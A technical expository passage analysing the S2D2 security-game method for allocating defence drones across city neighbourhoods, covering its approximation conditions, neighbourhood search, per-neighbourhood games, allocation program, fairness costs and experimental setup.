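Mutzari and colleagues prove that keeping each drone in one neighbourhood weakens the defence only slightly if the neighbourhoods meet four conditions. A division that meets them is called a *δ-coarsening*, where δ (delta) is a cut-off chosen by the planner. A location is *valuable* if its reward to the attacker is greater than δ, and S2D2 largely disregards the others.

For each neighbourhood, let *U* be the most that one attack drone can take when no defence drone is present, and *G* the expected amount it takes when one is. Let *L* and *K* be the city's losses in the same two cases, written as positive numbers. There are *n* neighbourhoods. As before, *A* and *D* are the numbers of attack and defence drones, *P* is the payload and *B* is the battery.

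| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Neighbourhoods are far apart | The distance from a valuable location to any location outside its neighbourhood is more than *B* |
| 2a. There are many of them | *n* > 4 × max(*A*, *D*) |
| 2b. They are of similar value | 4/3 × *U* in any neighbourhood is at least *U* in any other, apart from a small term in *δP* |
| 3. One attack drone can take nearly everything | *A* attack drones together take less than *U* + *δAP* |
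| 4. One defender makes a great difference | *G* < 3*U*/(64*n*) and *K* + *δP* < 3*L*/(8*n*) |

Condition 1 covers every location outside the neighbourhood, including those of no value, so valuable sites in different neighbourhoods must be more than twice the battery apart. Suppose the battery is 6 and two valuable sites are 12 steps apart. The location halfway between them is 6 steps from each and cannot belong to both neighbourhoods, so the condition fails unless the two sites are in the same one. With this battery, valuable sites in different neighbourhoods must be at least 13 steps apart.

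Condition 2a ensures that many neighbourhoods have no defender on any given day, so an attacker with several drones does better by spreading them across neighbourhoods. Condition 2b makes the choice of neighbourhood matter. Condition 3 holds if a single attack drone has enough payload and battery to visit every valuable location in its neighbourhood, because a second drone there would gain the attacker nothing more.

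### How the conditions limit the loss

If all four conditions hold, the players have strategies that respect the coarsening and form an *ε-approximate* strong Stackelberg equilibrium, with

ε = 2 × δ × *A* × *P*.

So the attacker's plan is within ε of his best response, and the defender's commitment is within ε of optimal. The proof takes any plan, changes it until it respects the coarsening, and adds up how much each change could reduce the payoff.

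An attacker whose drones would cross a neighbourhood boundary can make them stop at the boundary instead. Under Condition 1, every valuable location in another neighbourhood is out of range, so each strike he gives up would have gained him at most δ. He has at most *A* × *P* strikes, so he loses at most *δAP* by stopping his drones at the boundaries.

The attacker may also have sent two drones to the same neighbourhood. By condition 3, the second adds almost nothing, so he can move both to neighbourhoods where he has no drones. There are at least *n* − *A* of these, and the defender has only *D* drones, so the least protected ones have a defender with probability at most *D*/(*n* − *A*), which is below one third by condition 2a. Each attack drone's expected take is therefore at least two thirds of the undefended take in its new neighbourhood, which is at least three quarters of that in the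 old one by condition 2b. Together, the two drones have an expected take of at least 2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1 times the old neighbourhood's undefended take, so the attacker loses nothing by moving them, apart from small rewards that total at most another *δAP*.

This argument also requires that defence drones starting outside the neighbourhood cannot interfere. Suppose one of them catches the attack drone on its way to a valuable site. Both drones have flown the same number of steps when they meet, so the defence drone could have reached the site as quickly as the attack drone. It must therefore have started within *B* steps of a valuable site in another neighbourhood, which Condition 1 rules out.

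The same fact means that the defender loses at most *δAP* by keeping her drones inside their boundaries. If she has put two drones in one neighbourhood, she can remove one and spread its presence probability over the city, adding 3/(8*n*) in each neighbourhood under attack and 5/(8*n*) in each of the others. The increase is larger where there is no attack, so the attacker has no reason to switch.

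Condition 4 ensures that these sums hold. A neighbourhood that is not under attack may be worth only three quarters as much as one that is, so the increase of 5/(8*n*) there counts as 3.75/(8*n*). This exceeds 3/(8*n*) by 3/(32*n*). That margin must be more than twice what an attack drone can still take from a guarded neighbourhood, which gives the limit of 3/(64*n*). The second half of the condition ensures that the extra protection saves the city more than the removed drone did. The constants come from the steps of this proof, and a different proof might work with weaker ones.

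Mutzari and colleagues asked security experts to rate places in a city from 1 to 5. With four drones on each side, a payload of four and δ = 1, the error is at most 2 × 1 × 4 × 4 = 32. The attacker has 16 strikes and so can take at most 16 × 5 = 80 on this scale, which makes the bound 40 per cent of the maximum. The bound rises to 64 with δ = 2, and with δ = 3 it is 96, which is more than the attacker could take.

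The bound also has three weaknesses that do not depend on the numbers. First, it assumes that the attacker will choose whichever plan within ε of his best suits the defender most, whereas the usual tie-breaking convention assumes this only among plans that are equally good for him. With ε = 32, the defender's payoff assumes that he would give up as much as 32 to strike where it suits her.

The proof also covers only defences whose drones do not coordinate after take-off, although the rules of the game allow coordination. The comparison therefore leaves out defences in which two drones trap an intruder between them, and the theorem does not show how much better these might do.

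Finally, δ measures the attacker's rewards, while the defender cares about the city's penalties. A clinic worth 1 to the attacker and 5 to the city could count as negligible under the four conditions, but the bound on the city's loss makes sense only if negligible locations matter little to the city too. This mismatch makes little difference if penalties are close to rewards.

### How strict condition 4 is

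With four drones a side, condition 2a requires at least 17 neighbourhoods. Condition 4 then requires a defence drone to limit an attack drone to less than 3/(64 × 17), or about 0.28 per cent, of what it would gain undefended. Mutzari and colleagues explain that a defender can start at the centre of a neighbourhood and catch the attacker fairly quickly. But under their rules the attack drone can make its first strike before anyone can see it, which makes condition 4 almost impossible to meet, as a short calculation shows.

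When a neighbourhood had two equally valuable sites, like those on the 41-location map, a defence drone that waited at one of them at random cut the attacker's take from 2 to 0.5. No defence can do better, because the attacker starts with the site where the drone is less likely to be and succeeds at least half the time. The attacker therefore expects at least a quarter of the undefended take, about 90 times the share that condition 4 allows.

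More sites widen the gap between a guarded and an unguarded neighbourhood only a little, although Mutzari and colleagues suggest the gap could be much larger if drones had more payload and battery. With *k* equal sites and *k* strikes, the attacker's first strike succeeds with probability at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, so the attacker gains at most *k*²/(*k* − 1) times as much from an unguarded neighbourhood as from a guarded one. This ratio is 4 for two sites and 5.3 for four. To reach the required ratio of 363, each attack drone would have to carry enough payload for about 360 strikes.

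The condition can hold if one site is far more valuable than everything else nearby. With two sites, the lesser one must be worth less than about 1/360 of the greater. A drone that hovers over the main site then protects nearly everything in the neighbourhood without having to chase anyone, so each neighbourhood is in effect a single fixed site. The guarantee therefore applies only to cities for which the older models of simultaneous attacks would already be nearly adequate. It does not cover the cases where a drone loses the first target but saves the second and third, which led Mutzari and colleagues to build a sequential model.

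The 41-location map in their paper also fails the test, and they acknowledge that it does not meet conditions 2 and 4. They describe a drone that stays on one of the two sites in each neighbourhood, which halves the attacker's take. Choosing the site at random reduces it to a quarter, but with the map's three neighbourhoods, condition 4 requires a reduction by a factor of 64. They say in the example that four neighbourhoods would be enough for condition 2, but their formal definition requires more than eight when each side has two drones. With nine neighbourhoods, condition 4 would require a factor of 192.

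Conditions 2a and 4 also conflict, because 2a requires many neighbourhoods, while the limits in condition 4 shrink in proportion to their number. A city that faces ten attack drones needs at least 41 neighbourhoods, and a guarded neighbourhood may then yield at most 0.11 per cent of what it would yield undefended.

The second half of condition 4 cannot be met on the experts' scale. With δ = 1, a payload of four and 17 neighbourhoods, the city's loss in an undefended neighbourhood would have to exceed 181, even if a defence drone could prevent all damage. If the city's penalties are on the same scale, one attack drone with four strikes can cause a loss of at most 20. The bound of 32 therefore only illustrates the formula, because it would not apply to any city rated this way.

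Mutzari and colleagues call their definition "somewhat restrictive" and stress that only the proof depends on it. They expect good neighbourhoods to exist because important places tend to cluster, such as on Wall Street or among the government buildings in Washington. Clusters help with condition 1, since there may be long gaps between them. But a cluster of similar buildings breaks condition 4, and a cluster with more valuable buildings than an attack drone has strikes is likely to break condition 3.

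The restriction may do little harm to the defence even when the conditions fail. Suppose each side has four drones and there are 17 neighbourhoods far apart, each with two sites worth 1 to both sides. If the defence drones choose their neighbourhoods at random and never share one, each neighbourhood is guarded with probability 4/17. An attack drone destroys an average of two sites in an unguarded neighbourhood and 0.5 in a guarded one, so four attack drones in different neighbourhoods destroy about 6.6 sites on average.

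If the defence drones instead work in pairs, with a drone on each site, they protect two neighbourhoods completely but leave 15 with none, and the average loss rises to about 7.1. The first drone in a neighbourhood saves 1.5 sites and the second only 0.5 more, so spreading out is better even though condition 4 fails by a factor of 90. This result depends on the neighbourhoods being equally valuable and too far apart for drones to cross between them. A second drone would help more if one neighbourhood were much more valuable than the others or if a single drone could do little there alone.

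### Searching for neighbourhoods

Because the bound grows with δ, S2D2 searches for the smallest δ that gives a δ-coarsening. For each δ it tries, it links any two locations within *B* steps of each other if at least one of them is valuable. Locations connected by a chain of links form a neighbourhood. This produces as many neighbourhoods as condition 1 permits.

The algorithm then adds up the *P* highest rewards in each neighbourhood and discards any neighbourhood whose total is less than three quarters of the largest. It accepts the remaining ones if they pass four checks:

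- There are at least 4 × max(*A*, *D*) of them.
- None has more valuable locations than an attack drone has strikes.
- In each, a route through all the valuable locations fits within the battery.
- In each, a defence drone reduces the losses as much as condition 4 requires.

Finding the shortest route is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. S2D2 uses a standard solver that may return a longer route, so it sometimes rejects a division that qualifies. For the last check, it solves the game between one attack drone and one defence drone in each neighbourhood.

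Chains of valuable buildings can make the division fail in a city centre. With a battery of 6, a row of buildings each up to 12 steps from the next becomes a single neighbourhood, however long the row is. One attack drone cannot visit every building in a long row, so the division fails the second or third check. Raising δ removes some buildings from the list of valuable locations and may break the chain, but it also weakens the bound.

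S2D2 uses a binary search instead of trying every δ. It begins with the range from 1 to one more than the highest reward and tries the middle value. If the division passes, the search continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. With rewards up to 1,000, this takes about ten trials.

A binary search over δ works only if, whenever one δ fails, every smaller δ fails too. Mutzari and colleagues state that this holds, but it does not for the second half of condition 4, where *δP* is on the side that has to stay small. A larger δ can therefore fail where a smaller one passes.

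On the experts' scale, the search first tries δ = 3. With four drones a side, this would require a loss of more than 500 in each undefended neighbourhood, but the largest possible loss is 20. The search then moves up to δ = 5, where the requirement is even harder to meet, and stops. It fails in the same way on any scale unless the city's largest penalty is at least five times the attacker's largest reward. Trying small values of δ first would avoid this problem, though condition 4 would still be just as strict.

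### The fallback: weighted K-means

When the search fails, S2D2 forms neighbourhoods by *weighted K-means*, a standard method for sorting points into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each location to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its locations, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. The average is weighted by the city's penalty for losing each location, so the centres move towards the locations with the highest penalties.

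The number of neighbourhoods is proportional to the number of defence drones. Mutzari and colleagues used eight per drone in their tests, which gives 32 for four drones. Having many more would make the neighbourhoods very small and leave most of the city without a defender. If there were far fewer, the drones could cover every neighbourhood, but each would be too large for one drone to protect. S2D2 then sets δ so that neighbourhoods contain *P* valuable locations on average. With 32 neighbourhoods and a payload of four, δ is the reward of the 128th most rewarding location.

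K-means is fast and accounts for what the city stands to lose, but it measures distance by map coordinates instead of the number of steps between locations. It may therefore put two places on opposite banks of a river in the same cluster even though the network has no short path between them, and a cluster may not be connected. The method also ignores the battery, so an attack drone may cross several boundaries. No bound applies to the result, but S2D2 still did better than a simple greedy defence in most tests on real cities.

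### Junctions and boundary crossings

Without the distances that condition 1 requires, the best place for a defence drone may be between two neighbourhoods. A drone waiting at a junction with no value of its own, but near valuable sites in several neighbourhoods, can choose where to go once the attack has begun. Mutzari and colleagues note this possibility when they explain why the condition covers locations of no value.

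Suppose one defence drone faces one attack drone with two strikes and a battery of 6. There are two pairs of sites, each site is worth 1 to both sides, and the sites in a pair are four steps apart. A junction lies three steps from each of the four sites. An attack drone that strikes one site needs four more steps to reach the other site in the pair, so a defence drone at the junction always gets there first. The city loses 1 whichever pair the attacker chooses.

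If the pairs are in separate neighbourhoods and the drone may not cross between them, it can guard each pair only half the time. The city loses 2 when the attack is in the other neighbourhood and 0.5 on average when it is in the drone's own, or 1.25 overall. The restriction raises the loss by a quarter because the drone is assigned to one pair before anyone knows which pair is under attack. Where such a junction exists, a planner can avoid this increase by merging the two neighbourhoods, although the game in the larger neighbourhood takes longer to solve.

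A second problem arises when an attack drone crosses a boundary. Under a δ-coarsening, the attack drone can gain at most δ from each strike after crossing, so the defence drone may as well stop at the boundary. K-means can put a boundary between two important sites that are only a few steps apart. An attack drone could then strike the first and fly on to the second, while the nearest defence drone stops at the boundary even if it could have reached the second site in time.

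A defence drone in the second neighbourhood may take over, but there will seldom be one there. With four drones in 32 neighbourhoods, the other three are spread over 31, so the average chance that one of them is in the second neighbourhood is about one in ten. S2D2 also underestimates the damage in such cases, because its calculations treat each attack drone as staying where it starts. Some later methods drop the one-neighbourhood rule. For instance, *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) describes a method that reassigns defenders to attackers during the flight and limits how often they switch, because constant switching can make a defence unstable.

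## 2025: Choosing which neighbourhoods get a drone

After dividing the city into neighbourhoods, S2D2 must determine how a defence drone should move inside each one and how often each should have one. These decisions depend on each other. Attackers plan differently when they expect a neighbourhood to be undefended, so the drone's best moves depend on how often it is there. But the city cannot decide how often to send a drone without knowing how much damage it would prevent, which depends on how the drone moves. S2D2 therefore solves each neighbourhood's game for several possible frequencies, then chooses among them.

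### The game inside one neighbourhood

The *presence probability*, written λ (lambda), is the chance that the city has assigned a defence drone to a given neighbourhood. With four drones and 32 neighbourhoods, λ averages one eighth. The attacker knows λ but not whether a drone is there today. If an attack plan would gain him 10 in an unguarded neighbourhood and 2 in a guarded one, his expected gain is 10(1 − λ) + 2λ.

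Suppose a neighbourhood has two sites, worth 10 and 6 to both the attacker and the defender, that are too far apart for one attack drone to strike both. A defence drone, when present, waits at one site and stops any attack there. The table gives the best plan for several values of λ.

| Presence probability | Drone's time at the site worth 10, when present | Attacker expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
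| 0.2 | 100% | 8 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 5.63 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 3.75 |

When λ is below 0.4, the attacker goes for the site worth 10, even though the drone always waits there when it is in the neighbourhood, because the drone is usually absent. Mutzari and colleagues call such an attacker *greedy*, meaning that he picks the plan that would gain the most if there were no defender. Above 0.4, the drone has to divide its time between the sites, and each further increase in λ prevents less damage than before.

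### Discarding attack plans

A neighbourhood of 50 locations can have up to 8.9 million attack plans, far too many to compare one by one with every possible defence. Many can be ruled out because the attacker wants the largest expected gain. If a plan would take 10 from an undefended neighbourhood and a drone is present with probability λ, the plan takes at least 10(1 − λ) on average, even if the drone stops everything when present. Any plan that would take less than this with no defender is never the attacker's best response, whatever the defence drone does.

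S2D2 therefore finds the most that one attack drone could take from an empty neighbourhood and keeps only the plans that would take at least (1 − λ) times as much. In the two-site example, the rule discards the site worth 6 when λ is below 0.4, because the attacker then has no reason to strike it. Suppose that, on the experts' scale of 1 to 5, four strikes could take at most 20 from an empty neighbourhood. If the presence probability is one eighth, a plan must take at least 17.5, so S2D2 keeps only plans worth 18, 19 or 20.

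The rule works less well as λ rises, and at λ = 1 it discards no plans. If too many plans remain, S2D2 takes a random sample of them. Mutzari and colleagues expect high presence probabilities only where few neighbourhoods attract the attacker, which makes the problem smaller. They accept that sampling trades quality for speed. If the sample leaves out the attacker's best plan, S2D2 computes a defence against a weaker attacker than the real one and underestimates the city's loss.

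### The "catch" routine

The defence drone also has too many possible plans, because it can react to every move it sees. S2D2 reduces their number with a routine called `catch`, which handles the case where the attack plan is known. `catch` lists the planned strikes in order, ignoring sites worth less than δ to the city. For each strike it finds the defence drone's shortest path, and it returns the first strike that the drone can reach in time.

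For example, an attack drone might plan strikes at steps 1, 4 and 6, on sites that are 3, 5 and 5 steps from the defence drone. The defence drone would be too late for the first two but could save the third, so the answer is 3.

The routine finds the first site the drone can save, rather than the earliest point at which it could meet the intruder. The two methods give the city the same result against a single known plan. If the attacker has several possible plans, a slower path may be better because it can keep the drone within reach of other sites the attacker might be heading for. The patroller in De Nittis and Gatti's 2018 model took the longer route to an alarm for the same reason.

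S2D2 runs `catch` for every move the defence drone could make next and every attack plan still on the list. In an example with three possible moves and two remaining attack plans, each number below is the first strike the drone could prevent after that move, against that plan.

| Next move | Against attack plan 1 | Against attack plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | 2 | 3 |
| Fly north | 2 | 2 |
| Fly south | 3 | 1 |

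Flying north is never worse than hovering and is better against plan 2, so S2D2 discards hovering. It keeps the other two moves because each is better against one of the plans. For each move it keeps, it considers every step the attack drone could take next, removes the attack plans that do not fit that step, and repeats with one less unit of battery. It stops when the battery is empty or only one attack plan is left, in which case `catch` gives the answer. It then joins the pieces into complete rules of the form "fly north, and then, if the attack drone goes there, do this". To avoid solving the same situation twice, the program starts with an empty battery and works up one unit at a time.

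This procedure takes the attack drone's position at each step as given, but under the game's rules the city learns that position only after the first strike. Mutzari and colleagues do not explain how the procedure treats an attack drone that flies some distance before striking. If the procedure lets the defence drone react during that flight, it overstates what the defender can do.

### Linear programs for each neighbourhood

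Once both lists are shortened, S2D2 solves the neighbourhood's game with the method that Korzhyk and colleagues published in 2010, which needs one linear program for each attack plan. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of whole defence plans instead of single sites. With 200 attack plans and 500 defence plans, there are 200 linear programs, each with 500 unknowns and about 700 constraints.

In the two-site neighbourhood at λ = 0.5, there are two programs, one for each site the attacker might prefer. Let *c* be the share of its time that the drone, when present, spends at the site worth 10. The attacker then expects 10 − 5*c* from that site and 3 + 3*c* from the other. For him to prefer the site worth 10, *c* can be at most 0.875, and for him to prefer the site worth 6, *c* must be at least 0.875. The city's lowest possible loss is 5.63 in both programs because this example is zero-sum.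 If the city lost 12 instead of 6 when the second site was destroyed, the second program would give a loss of 11.25, and S2D2 would choose the first.

S2D2 repeats this for each neighbourhood and each λ in a grid of values. Most of the published tests used three values, 0, 0.5 and 1, which makes 96 small games for 32 neighbourhoods.

### One target per neighbourhood

The city-wide stage spreads the defence drones over the neighbourhoods, treating each one as a single target. Each neighbourhood gets at most one defence drone, so the defender can achieve any presence probabilities that add up to no more than the number of defence drones. The attacker sends each of his drones to a different neighbourhood, and the city's total loss is the sum of the losses in the neighbourhoods he chooses.

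This resembles the game with several simultaneous attacks that Korzhyk and colleagues solved in 2011, but in their game each extra bit of coverage on a site was worth the same as the last, whereas here a neighbourhood's value falls along a curve as coverage increases. Their method finds a Nash equilibrium, while S2D2 searches for the defender's best commitment. With curves, an allocation that no small change can improve may still be worse than a very different one.

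The attacker's threshold rule from that game does survive, because his gains still add up across neighbourhoods. For *A* attack drones and *D* defence drones, S2D2 chooses the presence probabilities, the neighbourhoods under attack and a threshold θ (theta) so as to make the city's expected loss as small as possible, subject to these conditions:

- The presence probabilities add up to *D*, and none is more than 1.
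- The attacker strikes exactly *A* neighbourhoods.
- He expects at least θ from each neighbourhood he strikes.
- He expects at most θ from each neighbourhood he leaves alone.

The last two conditions prevent the program from assuming a convenient attacker. Without them, it could guard one neighbourhood heavily and then reduce the predicted loss by supposing that he strikes there anyway. (The paper's pseudocode sets the total presence to *A* instead of *D*, a misprint that the equations in the text do not share.)

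Whether the attacker strikes a neighbourhood is a yes-or-no choice, while the presence probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. A problem that combines both types of unknown is a *mixed-integer program*. These problems are NP-hard in general, but good commercial and free solvers exist. With four attack drones and 32 neighbourhoods, the attacker can choose from 35,960 sets of targets, but a solver can usually rule out most of them in groups.

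The solvers need the expressions to be linear, and the curves are known only at the grid points. S2D2 joins these points with straight lines. Standard techniques then turn the joined lines into linear conditions, adding a few yes-or-no unknowns per neighbourhood.

With few grid points, the lines can be quite inaccurate. In the two-site neighbourhood above, the three-point grid gives a line from 10 at λ = 0 to 5.63 at λ = 0.5, so the estimated payoff at λ = 0.4 is 6.5, but the true payoff is 6. Suppose the city's only drone must also protect another neighbourhood, with a single site worth 15. The best plan sends the drone to the two-site neighbourhood 40 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 6. With the three-point line, the program would send it there 42 per cent of the time, so the attacker could get 6.32 from the other neighbourhood.

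In a zero-sum game, the lines never understate the damage. A city could choose at random between the plans for two grid points and get the average of their results, so the true curve never rises above the line between them. This guarantee doesn't apply to games that are not zero-sum, which Mutzari and colleagues' payoffs allow.

They also bound the total error when the four conditions on neighbourhoods hold, by adding twice the error in the neighbourhood payoffs to the earlier bound of 2*δAP*, where *P* is the payload. If S2D2 treated every attacker as greedy to save time, the payoff error could be as large as λ times *P* times the highest reward. With a presence probability of one eighth, a payload of four and a top rating of 5, that maximum is 2.5 out of a possible 20, but errors in several attacked neighbourhoods can add up.

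### Three neighbourhoods and one drone

In a small example of the allocation, a city has three neighbourhoods where an unopposed attack drone could do 12, 8 and 4 units of damage. Each side has one drone, and the game is zero-sum. A defence drone halves the damage where it is present, as a drone that stays at a single site does on the 41-location map. To keep the arithmetic simple, damage in each neighbourhood falls linearly as the defence drone's presence there rises.

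If the drone is in the richest neighbourhood with probability *p* and in the second with probability 1 − *p*, the attacker expects 12 − 6*p* from the richest and 8 − 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p* from the second. These are equal at *p* = 0.8, where the loss is 7.2. The third neighbourhood is worth only 4 even without protection, so the attacker has no reason to go there. In the program, the threshold θ is 7.2, the first two neighbourhoods are on it, and the third is below it.

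| Plan | Presence at 12, 8 and 4 | Loss if presence halves the damage | Loss if presence stops everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan if presence halves the damage | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Best plan if presence stops everything | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Always the richest neighbourhood | 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 |
| In proportion to value | 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 | 9 | 6 |
| Equal split | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 10 | 8 |

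The greedy defence that Mutzari and colleagues use for comparison allocates drones in proportion to each neighbourhood's value. Here, that rule does worse than leaving the drone in the richest neighbourhood every day, because it spends a sixth of the drone's time on a neighbourhood that the attacker would not choose and too little on the one that he would.

A less effective drone should generally be in the richest neighbourhood more often. If its presence prevents all damage, the best split is 0.6 for the richest neighbourhood and 0.4 for the second, as in the two-site city with the same values. If its presence only halves the damage, the drone needs to be in the richest neighbourhood more often to make it as unattractive to an attacker as the second. In general, if presence prevents a fraction *r* of the damage, the best share for the richest neighbourhood is 0.4 + 0.2/*r*. This share reaches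 1 when *r* is one third, so a drone that prevents a third of the damage or less should always stay there.

This makes the neighbourhood game's estimate of *r* important. A planner who believes that a drone's presence stops all damage would choose probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If presence only halves the damage, the city would lose 8.4 instead of 7.2, which is more than it would lose without randomising.

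The best plan also changes if the attacker has two drones. He would then strike both of the richer neighbourhoods whatever the city did, so there is no benefit in making them equally attractive. The defence drone should stay in the richest neighbourhood, where it saves 6. The total loss is then 14, compared with 14.4 under the 0.8 and 0.2 split.

### Why a neighbourhood can go without

The poorest neighbourhood never gets a drone because the attacker can do better elsewhere, even when the other places are guarded. The same was true of the third site, worth 4, in the earlier one-drone city. The neighbourhood would need to be worth more than 7.2 before the best plan gave it any cover. If a drone stopped every attack where it was present, that threshold would fall to 4.8, so better drones lead to wider coverage.

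This reasoning depends on the ratings being accurate. If the third neighbourhood were really worth 10 to both sides, the attacker would strike it and the city would lose 10. Guarding it one day in ten as a precaution would reduce the loss only to 9.5, so a city that doubts its ratings would do better to improve them.

S2D2 can also leave neighbourhoods uncovered before the allocation begins, because its search for a division drops those worth less than three quarters as much as the most valuable one. Mutzari and colleagues reason that, with more than four neighbourhoods per drone, at least one must be unguarded at least three days in four, so the attacker would not choose a low-value one.

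The argument has a gap, because the neighbourhood that is so often unguarded may not be among the richest. Suppose each side has one drone, a defending drone stops any attack on the neighbourhood where it is stationed, and the neighbourhoods are worth 12, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 8.9. S2D2 would drop the last one and spread the drone over the other five so that the attacker expects 7.6 from each. The attacker would then strike the dropped neighbourhood and take 8.9. If the program had included all six, the expected loss would have been 7.8. In S2D2's fallback method, based on K-means clustering, the program decides which neighbourhoods to leave out, instead of S2D2 dropping some in advance.

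### What a fair share costs

Officials who must appear fair could guarantee every neighbourhood a minimum drone presence, which adds one condition per neighbourhood to the program. The guarantee has the following effect in the three-neighbourhood city with a drone that halves the damage.

| Guaranteed minimum presence | Presence at 12, 8 and 4 | City's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 7.20 |
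| 0.10 | 0.76, 0.14, 0.10 | 7.44 |
| 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 8.40 |
| 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 10.00 |

A small guaranteed minimum weakens the defence only slightly, but the effect grows faster as the minimum rises. Up to a minimum of one eighth, the two richer neighbourhoods both give up drone time. Beyond that, the second-richest is also at its minimum, so all the extra time comes from the richest, which is the one the attacker will strike.

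*Cost of Equity in Homeland Security Resource Allocation* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Shan and Zhuang modelled a government that divides 675 million dollars among 47 American urban areas. It reserves part of the money for equal shares and spends the rest as effectively as it can against an attacker who sees how the money was divided. In their example, each extra million dollars spent on an area cuts the chance of a successful attack there by about 1 per cent.

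| Share of budget divided equally | Areas that get more than the equal share | New York's total ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 299 | 20.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 275 | 26.5 |
| 40% | 3 | 249 | 34.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 14 | 357.8 |

The middle rows correspond to real policy. Before 2008, federal rules guaranteed each state 0.75 per cent of certain security grants, which distributed about 40 per cent of the money without regard to risk. In 2008 the government halved the guarantee. The effectiveness figure is only illustrative, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to actual losses, but the steep rise at the end follows from the model's structure. New York accounts for more than half of the total value at risk but would get about 2 per cent of the money under an equal split.

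The advantage of the best plan over an equal split varies a lot between games. In the three-neighbourhood city, the best plan's loss is 28 per cent lower than an equal split's. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), which presents software for problems where one side plans around the other's best response, reports a reduction of about 80 per cent in a randomly generated security game. This single example shows that the gap can be large, but not how large it usually is.

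Fairness rules can also have very little downside. Bucarey and Labbé tested theirs on Ñuñoa, a municipality in Santiago, Chile, using 250 areas and 120 police units. The plan without fairness rules left some high-income and low-income areas uncovered. When they required each income group's protection to stay within 10 per cent of its share of the population, both kinds of area gained patrols. They judged that the rules had no significant impact on the optimal allocation, but they gave no payoffs for this case. Ñuñoa had nearly one police unit for every two areas. A city with four drones for 32 neighbourhoods has only one for every eight, so each day it promises to a safe neighbourhood takes up a larger share of its total drone time.

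In practice, guarantees may apply to whole districts, or to boroughs made up of several districts, as well as to single places. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (2024) studies minimum and maximum shares for groups of locations. If any two groups either don't overlap or one contains the other, a simple greedy method with a few extra units comes within a constant factor of the best result. S2D2's neighbourhoods can straddle district boundaries, so a planner would first have to decide how much of a drone's presence counts towards each district.

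Equal presence is only one idea of fairness. Shan and Zhuang point out that the usual best plan equalises expected losses among the defended places, which is also a form of equity. By that standard, the residents of the third neighbourhood have no complaint, because an attack there would cause a loss of 4, while an attack on either of the other two would cause an average loss of 7.2 even with the drone. They might reply that the ratings measure the value of buildings and services, and that a smaller total can still be a heavy loss for a small population.

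The conflict eases if the city has more drones. With two drones and one attacker, the three-neighbourhood city would keep one drone in the richest neighbourhood all the time, and the attacker could still take 6 there. The second neighbourhood needs the other drone only half the time to be no more attractive a target. The city can therefore promise the third neighbourhood that drone on the remaining days without increasing its expected loss.

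## 2025: Tests on 80 cities and on expert ratings of six

Mutzari and colleagues ran S2D2 on street maps of 80 cities, which had from about 2,200 to about 277,000 locations each. The cities are on every continent except Africa and Antarctica, and the maps come from OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project. By default, each side had four drones, and the attack drones had a payload of 4 and a battery of 6. Each city usually had 32 neighbourhoods.

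### Where the values came from

Street maps do not show how much each location is worth, so for the 80 cities Mutzari and colleagues drew each location's value to the attacker at random from either a log-normal or a Zipf distribution. Both distributions give a few locations very high values and most locations low ones. With the log-normal settings, half the locations are worth less than 1, but about one in 44 is worth more than 2,900. The city's penalty for losing a location is the location's value to the attacker with a random change, so the two are close but the game is not zero-sum.

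Mutzari and colleagues expect important sites to cluster in real cities, but the tests' random values spread them across the map. In a city of 28,671 locations and 32 neighbourhoods, S2D2 counts the top 128 locations as valuable, or one in 224. On a regular street grid, at most 84 other locations lie within six steps of any site. Fewer than four in ten valuable sites would have another in range, and in the largest city only about one in 25 would. Most attack drones could make only one important strike, so pursuing them afterwards would save little. These tests therefore mainly test the guarding of single sites, which the older models already covered.

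The other data came from seven senior defence and security officials from the United States, the European Union, Asia and the Middle East. They rated 14 types of facility from 1 to 5, marked areas on city maps and gave each area a value. Three of the six cities are in the United States, two are in the Middle East, and one is an Asian city of more than 20 million people.

| Median rating | Types of facility |
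|---|---|
| 5 | National leadership buildings, security installations, electricity and gas plants |
| 4 | Ministries, hospitals, water and sanitation plants, industrial and hazardous-materials areas, transport hubs, densely populated areas |
| 3 | Municipal buildings, tourist sites, financial districts, shopping and entertainment areas, sports arenas |

S2D2 adds these ratings together, so losing two sports arenas counts as worse than losing the seat of government. The officials probably did not intend their ratings to be added. They also gave each place one rating instead of separate values for the attacker and the city. The penalties again came from random changes to the rewards, so the tests do not include an attacker whose priorities differ systematically from the city's. Such attackers were the main reason for not making the game zero-sum.

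### The greedy baseline and the attacker

Mutzari and colleagues compared S2D2 with one simpler defence that uses the same neighbourhoods. It assigns each drone to a neighbourhood at random, with probability proportional to the damage that four strikes could do there. The draws are independent, so two drones can end up in the same neighbourhood. With 32 equally valuable neighbourhoods, this would happen on about 18 per cent of days.

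The defence drone starts at a random location in its neighbourhood. When it sees an attack drone, it looks for the valuable site closest to the attacker that it can reach before the attacker, then moves one step towards that site. It repeats this choice at every step. If it sees several attack drones, it chases the nearest.

Starting at a random location puts the baseline drone at a serious disadvantage, because an S2D2 drone can choose where to wait. In the city with 28,671 locations, an average neighbourhood has about 900, so the baseline drone starts within six steps of any particular site less than 10% of the time. In the largest city, it does so about 1% of the time.

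The baseline adapts a method from Chen, Zhou and Tomlin's *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (2016). For each pair of defender and attacker, the original method determines whether the defender is certain to stop the attacker, however the attacker moves. It then matches defenders with attackers to stop as many as possible, which guarantees a minimum number of interceptions. The baseline still pairs a defender with one attacker but drops the matching and the guarantee, so beating the baseline does not show that S2D2 would beat the original method.

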